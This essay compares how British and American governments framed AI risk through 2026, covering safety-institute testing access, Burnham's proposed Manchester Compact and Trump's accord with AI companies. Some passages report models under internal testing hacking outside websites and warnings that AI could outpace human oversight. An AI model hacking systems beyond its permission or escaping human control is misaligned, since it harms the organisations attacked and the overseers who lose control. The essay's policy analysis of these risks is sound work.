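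The AISI appears last on the list of AI projects. It and CAISI would share a mission to promote secure AI innovation by developing standards for measuring models, improving their understanding of the most advanced ones and exchanging staff. The rest of the list is about growth, including American and British exports of chips, data centres and models. The passage on AI doesn't mention a danger to everyone, and the one on nuclear energy speaks of beating "strategic competitors to market dominance". This language was much closer than the Bletchley Declaration's to the American way of talking about technology in 2025, which is the sort of shift in British language that the alliance explanation predicts.

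The agreement was not binding and committed no money. Either government could end it with notice, and it would take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the trade deal the two countries had reached that spring. This condition tied cooperation between two testing institutes to disputes about food and taxes.

In mid-December Washington suspended the agreement. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported the British explanation that the Americans wanted concessions outside technology. Fattahi lists the disputes as Britain's tax on digital services, its food safety standards and its Online Safety Act. According to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025), the British government said it was focused on resuming talks promptly. Because the memorandum left existing agreements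 untouched, the suspension did not by itself end the institutes' 2024 partnership.

London had not given way by then, since Washington was complaining about its refusal to change those rules. Ministers were apparently more willing to risk a prestigious technology agreement than to upset farmers, shoppers and parents. The Paris AI summit statement had no such group of voters behind it, which may be why it was easier to abandon.

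### The Norwegian and Finnish initiative, September 2026

On 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN General Assembly's main week, Norway and Finland launched a call for international control of AI. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reported that more than 20 countries had joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. The declaration called for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory measures before companies release models. Britain did not sign, although *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) described pressure on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to do so.

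Burnham gave his reason in his speech to the Assembly the next day. Britain would work through its coming G20 presidency, and that effort would "bring together welcome initiatives from others", including Norway's. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same audience that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. Burnham also announced a new AI defence partnership with Washington to protect critical infrastructure, but *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) noted that he gave no further details.

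Darren Jones, Starmer's former chief secretary, gave the other explanation. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* quoted him as saying that Britain's special access to American models, through the AISI, "is partly why" the government would want to stay "in lock step" with the United States. Jones described this motive without defending it. He called the signatories Britain's "natural allies", saw no reason Britain could not sign, and suggested that it offer to broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply the text.

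The list of signatories supports his explanation. Canada belongs to the Five Eyes and trades far more with the United States than Britain does, yet it signed, so an ally can sign such a text without ending the alliance. But only Britain, among foreign governments, had access to test Anthropic's Mythos for safety that spring. Burnham also had another reason that Canada lacked, since a government that hopes to get Trump to agree to something at the G20 may not want to start by signing what he has just denounced. Both were reasons to refuse, so the refusal alone cannot show which mattered more.

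Burnham may have stayed out to protect the institute's access, but that access was already in doubt. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the AISI first, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. British officials saw American companies falling into line with the Trump administration, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

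Burnham's caution brought no immediate reward. Three days after his speech, the press reported that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British saw them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the explanation: "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

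By 11 October the White House had reversed the block on British testing, as Butcher (2026) reported from *The Telegraph* in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Perhaps Burnham's refusal to sign made the reversal easier, or perhaps the administration was repeating what it had done in June, when it imposed a restriction and dropped it within weeks. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already called the administration's approach to controlling powerful models volatile.

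London also found another way to cooperate with Norway. On 12 November the two countries' AI ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under it, the AISI and its Norwegian counterpart would share methods for testing models, and the governments would look for ways their international initiatives could support each other. The statement, which creates no obligations, gave Britain some of the cooperation offered in September without the public disagreement with Trump.

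### The case for staying close

British ministers say closeness to Washington makes Britain useful to other countries, and they do not describe their policy as giving way. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary responsible for the AISI in April 2026, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute after it had shown that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. She added that working with them should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. The institute could offer those lessons only because an American company had given it access to the model.

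Burnham made the same case at the UN when he offered Britain as an "honest broker" and named the American alliance first among its qualifications, before its ties with Europe, China and India. More than 20 governments can agree on rules for AI, but if the country with most of the leading laboratories rejects them, somebody has to talk to it. Taylor credits the AISI with keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents. In December Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain could lead on preventing loss of control over AI, but needed the support of both countries.

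Bletchley is the best precedent for this view, since Britain brought American and Chinese officials to the same summit. But Biden's administration willingly took part, sending Harris and Raimondo, and Biden himself met Xi two weeks later. The evidence that Britain can persuade an unwilling American government is much weaker. Britain failed to get an exemption in June 2026, and in October it regained access that it had held only weeks before.

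Governments can also gain access to the models without being close to Washington. The European Union's AI Act gives its AI Office legal power to request information from developers and evaluate general-purpose models, as RUSI notes. In early June 2026 the EU also negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The EU's market is much larger than Britain's, which helps, but the EU had no more protection than Britain when Lutnick's letter arrived a few days later.

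Some British proposals would make access to models less dependent on goodwill. In August the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026) reported that security ministers from the Five Eyes countries had promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models". In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British policy. A law could compel a company that sells in Britain, but it could not make Washington license an export, and an American company caught between the two governments might stop selling in Britain. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. For the most important models, Britain would be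 asking Washington to give up a power it had only just discovered it could use.

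## Did the difference survive changes of government?

Keir Starmer's Labour government replaced Sunak's in July 2024, Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, and Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 without a general election. By the end of 2026, Chinese models had come closer to American ones, but the United States and China were still the two contenders for the lead in AI, and Britain was still a middle power. If a country's position determines how it frames AI, Britain should have kept describing a shared danger and the United States a race, whoever was in office.

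The 2026 handover from Starmer to Burnham is the clearest comparison, because both led the same party and dealt with the same American president. Neither a change of party nor a new administration in Washington can explain why they spoke so differently about AI.

### Growth first under Starmer

Labour came to power in 2024 on a manifesto that promised firmer AI regulation than Sunak's, with binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned laws, repeated the idea more vaguely. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with Trump's administration. Britain still had no such law when Starmer left office.

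Keir Starmer put his effort into growth. In January 2025 he accepted all fifty recommendations of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, including a twentyfold increase in the state's AI computing power by 2030. Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Rishi Sunak, wrote the plan. He wanted the government to keep supporting the AISI, but he devoted most of the plan to data centres, public services and British AI companies. Clifford's work for two prime ministers with different priorities suggests that the prime minister's choice mattered more than the adviser's.

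Starmer's ministers could have continued Sunak's diplomacy with China. When the foreign secretary, David Lammy, visited Beijing in October 2024, Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, urged him to raise the safety of the most advanced models. Starmer's government never made the issue a prominent part of its foreign policy. Within a few days in February 2025, it refused to sign the Paris statement and renamed the AISI.

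Peter Kyle, Starmer's first technology secretary, had called Sunak an "inaction man" over AI in 2023. In September 2025 Kyle told an audience in the City of London that he wanted AI to benefit "every person and community in the country" and to spread wealth beyond the capital (Kyle, 2025, *Peter Kyle’s Mansion House Speech 2025*). Starmer opened London Tech Week in June 2026 by saying it was always tempting "to jump straight to the future", but he began instead with Warrington, a town in north-west England that had once been a centre of soap-making (Starmer, 2026, *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*). According to TechRadar's *Innovation is in this country's DNA* (2026), he wanted people to feel hopeful about the future, and the harm he dwelt on was children sending and receiving explicit messages.

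Starmer therefore spoke about AI much as Sunak's ministers had in March 2023, before the turn to safety. This counts against the structural argument, because Britain had as much reason as before to convene other countries and its prime minister mostly chose not to. But the AISI, an institute in the science department, went on testing models and hiring researchers throughout, so work on the shared danger continued there while the prime minister focused on other things.

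### Burnham takes up the shared danger

Burnham seemed unlikely to change this. A few weeks before the handover, Naughton (2026) wrote in *The six principles of AI* that if Burnham had done much thinking about AI, "he's been keeping it to himself". Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, wondered whether a "not a priority" policy on AI would survive an AI shock. In his first statement to Parliament as prime minister, on 1 September, Burnham promised a "clear, coherent and credible approach" to economic growth (ThePrint, *Andy Burnham pledges 'clear' growth plan in first Parliament address*, 2026).

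Within weeks Burnham had to answer questions about extinction. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had said there was a greater than 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity within ten years, and the press had reported that Anthropic was withholding a new model from British testers. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report about the model in the Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safe, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He added that he had given his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table.

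At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Burnham went much further. In the speech that presented Britain as an "honest broker", he called for one worldwide set of rules for frontier AI and said that governments had to heed insiders' warnings of a threat to humanity's existence. Hits Radio reported that British officials had also threatened the companies with legislation if they did not give the country full sight of new models. Burnham also argued that decisions about AI belonged to "elected governments who serve working people", a point Sunak had not emphasised. He would pursue the worldwide rules in 2027, when Britain would chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

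Burnham gave his strongest warning on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the chairs of the Commons select committees, who question the prime minister several times a year. He said AI was close to a "tipping point" at which systems might improve themselves without human direction. His evidence was a letter that had arrived the day before from the AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They told him that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" whether AI could build a more capable successor with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

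The directors' central judgement was that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability "to oversee and control them". They again said they believed this but were very unsure of it. They also wrote that existing safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof the methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read out the directors' caveats, but his own wording was firmer. Ministers had also used firmer wording than their officials in 2023.

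Burnham asked other governments to agree on four guardrails, which he hoped they would adopt as a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them. People should be able to make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and intervene. Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham suggested to the committee that the experts might work inside the laboratories. Finally, AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

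In 2023 Sunak put loss of human control last on his list of dangers, but Burnham made it the main subject. He named no rival state as the danger, and his compact would need both China and the United States to sign. His government, four months into office, had adopted a stronger version of Bletchley's shared-danger view.

Burnham's measures were milder than his language. He would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the AISI would publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami. The Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI and defending public services against cyberattack, but officials did not say how much was for testing. Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent, so he still relied on their goodwill, as Sunak had. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought the timetable could "shift dramatically", judging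 by Burnham's first months in office.

The people behind the warning provide some continuity with 2023. Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors who signed the letter, had been Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street. Burnham had spoken that weekend to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Sunak had met the same three men in May 2023. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript published by the Labour MP who questioned him (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Sunak's personal interest had thus left behind an organisation that could alert Burnham, who had shown little interest of his own. Had Sunak kept to the growth policy of March 2023, Burnham might have heard the same warnings from the companies, but he would have had no state laboratory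 to help him judge whether they were credible.

### From a Manhattan Project to a "globalist scheme"

American officials and advisers were calling for a race before Trump returned to office. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to monitor the effects of trade with China, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every cognitive task. Leading AI and cloud companies would get multiyear contracts. The defence secretary would give the project's supplies the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make companies report on their models.

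The leaders of both parties in Congress choose the commissioners, and Biden was still president, so the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI was not simply Trump's. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries quick to exploit new technology had often shifted the balance of power, and that China was racing toward AGI. Critics objected that the commissioners had offered little evidence of such a race. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the earlier commission on AI and national security, also opposed a Manhattan Project. In March 2025 he argued with two co-authors, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, that Beijing would see one as an attempt to gain permanent dominance and might sabotage it. Schmidt had long wanted America to stay ahead of China, and he was objecting only to this way of competing.

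Congress did not create the programme. The closest equivalent was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), it directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into a single system for AI research. Some of those laboratories date from the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is scientific discovery in general, not AGI.

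Trump set out his own policy in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. His officials described winning the AI race as essential to the economy and national security, and Trump wrote in the introduction that AI could "reshape the global balance of power", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The plan contains more than ninety proposed actions, most of them to remove regulation, build data centres or export American technology. One is to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that govern AI.

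Some of the less noticed proposals would have suited Sunak. Officials wanted CAISI, the renamed American safety institute, to test frontier models for dangers to national security. They also wanted research on how AI systems work internally, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. The administration had dropped the language of shared danger but kept several of the remedies, arguing that they protected Americans.

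The Trump administration was firmest in rejecting international control of AI. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke at a summit in New Delhi about rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Helberg, by then an under secretary of state, was in the American delegation. In September, a few hours before Burnham's speech, Trump denounced any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, which he now called "super intelligence", in his own UN address. He said his government would "encourage it, not rein it in", and would watch it through the Department of Justice. He had previously called worries about AI safety a "hoax".

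The contrast with London that day was sharper than any in 2023, when Harris and Raimondo came to Britain with safety policies of their own. The funding gap between the two institutes also remained. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the American institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the AISI's budget.

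### Three awkward cases for the rivalry view

Trump's actions did not always match his talk of a race. Biden's rivalry policy had relied mainly on controlling exports of advanced chips. In December 2025 Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip too powerful to export to China under Biden's rules, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of such sales, among them his adviser David Sacks, argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and stop depending on American technology. Opponents thought Washington was handing computing power to its rival. Both sides said they wanted America to win the race, but they disagreed on the main policy question, whether to sell China advanced chips.

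Three days after his UN speech, Trump reached an agreement on AI with Xi, who was in Washington on a state visit. The two governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and open a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026) wrote in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

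The two accounts of the agreement differ slightly in wording. The White House announced that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses only "artificial intelligence". Beijing may have accepted the term in the talks and then ignored it at home. Kratsios also set a limit on the agreement, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

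On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump gathered the heads of American technology companies to sign a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord as a deliberately light one-page text, which Trump called "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

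On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order, including its compulsory reporting rule. Twenty months later he adopted something like the voluntary commitments that many of the same companies had signed under Biden in July 2023. His version has since become more specific. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had until the end of the month to form safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by the end of January 2027.

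| | Proposed Manchester Compact | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who would sign or has signed | G20 governments, including China | Six American companies |
| Outside checks | Independent experts, perhaps inside laboratories | Outside evaluators and board oversight |
| What it is meant to protect | Human control over AI | Trust in American companies, and their freedom to press ahead |
| Status in December 2026 | A proposal for November 2027 | Signed, "morally binding" |

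Both governments thus wanted outsiders to check the companies' safety work. They disagreed about whether other countries should have any say in the rules.

The government was also reviewing the models itself, under a June 2026 executive order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defences and keep America ahead. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the administration to publish its framework for the reviews, because Congress was preparing its own rules and could not see how the existing ones worked (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). An administration that called safety concerns a hoax had therefore set up reviews of frontier models, though it kept the details from the public.

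Trump's language about AI "guardrails" changed considerably that autumn. In September he wrote on social media that the only guardrails AI needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In November he met Xi again, in Shenzhen, and said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details. The Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no written statement from the talks that included this agreement.

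On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI lacked "the guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase", and he called his own four points "global guardrails" because "then we are all talking the same language". Borrowing the term was tactful, and probably sensible if he wants Trump's signature in 2027. But Trump used it to mean an understanding between two powers, while Burnham wanted twenty governments to agree on how outsiders would check developers.

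### Are the talks a way of managing rivalry?

The dialogue with Xi may simply be how rivals manage a contest that neither means to give up, as Washington and Moscow did throughout the Cold War. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that the two found common interests in preventing accidental nuclear war, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and limiting chemical and biological weapons, without becoming friends. It presents frontier AI safety as the modern equivalent.

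Biden's record strongly supports this reading. He tightened the chip controls in October 2023 and agreed with Xi a month later to hold talks on AI. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, and late that year Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump disagreed with Biden about almost everything else in AI policy, but he also combined competition with talks, as a structural explanation predicts.

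Neither the United States nor China has promised anything that would slow it down. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said both countries had an interest in avoiding catastrophe, but that their faith in AI as a means of competing made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), which quoted Kreps, also quoted Trump telling reporters earlier in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

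On the other reading, leaders can change how they frame AI while their country's position stays the same. The best evidence comes from Britain, which remained a middle power under Sunak, Starmer and Burnham, though each spoke of AI differently. Within months, Sunak moved from stressing growth to warning of catastrophe. Starmer returned to growth, and Burnham's warnings went further than Sunak's. Britain's position allowed all three to act as convener, but it cannot explain why Starmer largely did not.

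The evidence of a change in Washington is thinner. Trump's remark in Shenzhen was very different from his post in September, but he often speaks differently to different audiences, and he had reason to sound agreeable in China just after meeting Xi. A real change of framing would show in concessions, such as accepting a joint limit on training that both countries could inspect, or supporting a law that bound American companies whatever China did. He has done neither, and Kratsios's warning about "global governance" suggests that his advisers intend to keep it that way.

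Predictions made earlier in Trump's term help a little to separate the two readings. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argued that a president who had vowed to be a peacemaker could make an "AI deal" with China part of his legacy. *AI's Great Power Paradox*, a commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, expressed doubt that his administration would agree to substantive talks on global governance. Both were partly right, since Trump made a modest deal with Beijing and refused a global one. That choice is natural for a government that sees AI as a contest, because talks between two powers give third countries no say over what American companies may build.

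The two readings suit different countries. Rivalry managed by talks describes Washington well, because the president's words changed a great deal while US commitments hardly changed. London changed its framing and then changed it back, but its position stayed the same. A middle power may have more freedom in how it speaks because it has less of a lead to protect.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

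Neither reading explains why London and Washington both paid much more attention to AI's dangers between September and November 2026, when only London had a new leader. Both had seen the same events. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that models they were testing internally had hacked other organisations' websites, and the companies paused training until they had strengthened their safeguards. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what he saw as recklessness, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, and Altman said that "American competitive pressure" should never "justify recklessness".

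The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that by the middle of that month, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi. On the day the companies signed the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems. Basu called the accord Washington's response to "the most alarming run" of safety failures so far.

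Something similar had happened in 2023, when Sunak shifted his growth policy toward safety in response to ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it. Chatham House (2026) had argued in March that governance was in deadlock because the United States and China both put national advantage first, and that governments should prepare for a crisis that might make coordination possible. Events that autumn partly supported this argument. Trump moved toward talks and audits, but the incidents had done limited damage and led to few firm commitments.

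Trump's case is the better evidence that incidents matter, because he was president throughout. Burnham's is less clear because he took office in the same month that the companies disclosed the hacking, so either his arrival or the incidents could explain the change. He cited incidents to MPs, saying that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that one attack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Starmer, who never had to respond to any of this as prime minister, might have given much the same speech.

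Even so, the two governments drew different conclusions from the same events. Trump opened a private channel to his main rival and left American companies to police themselves, while Burnham asked for standards that every G20 government could examine. Fear of accidents seems to have led both leaders to take up the subject, but their countries' positions still influenced whom they wanted to involve.
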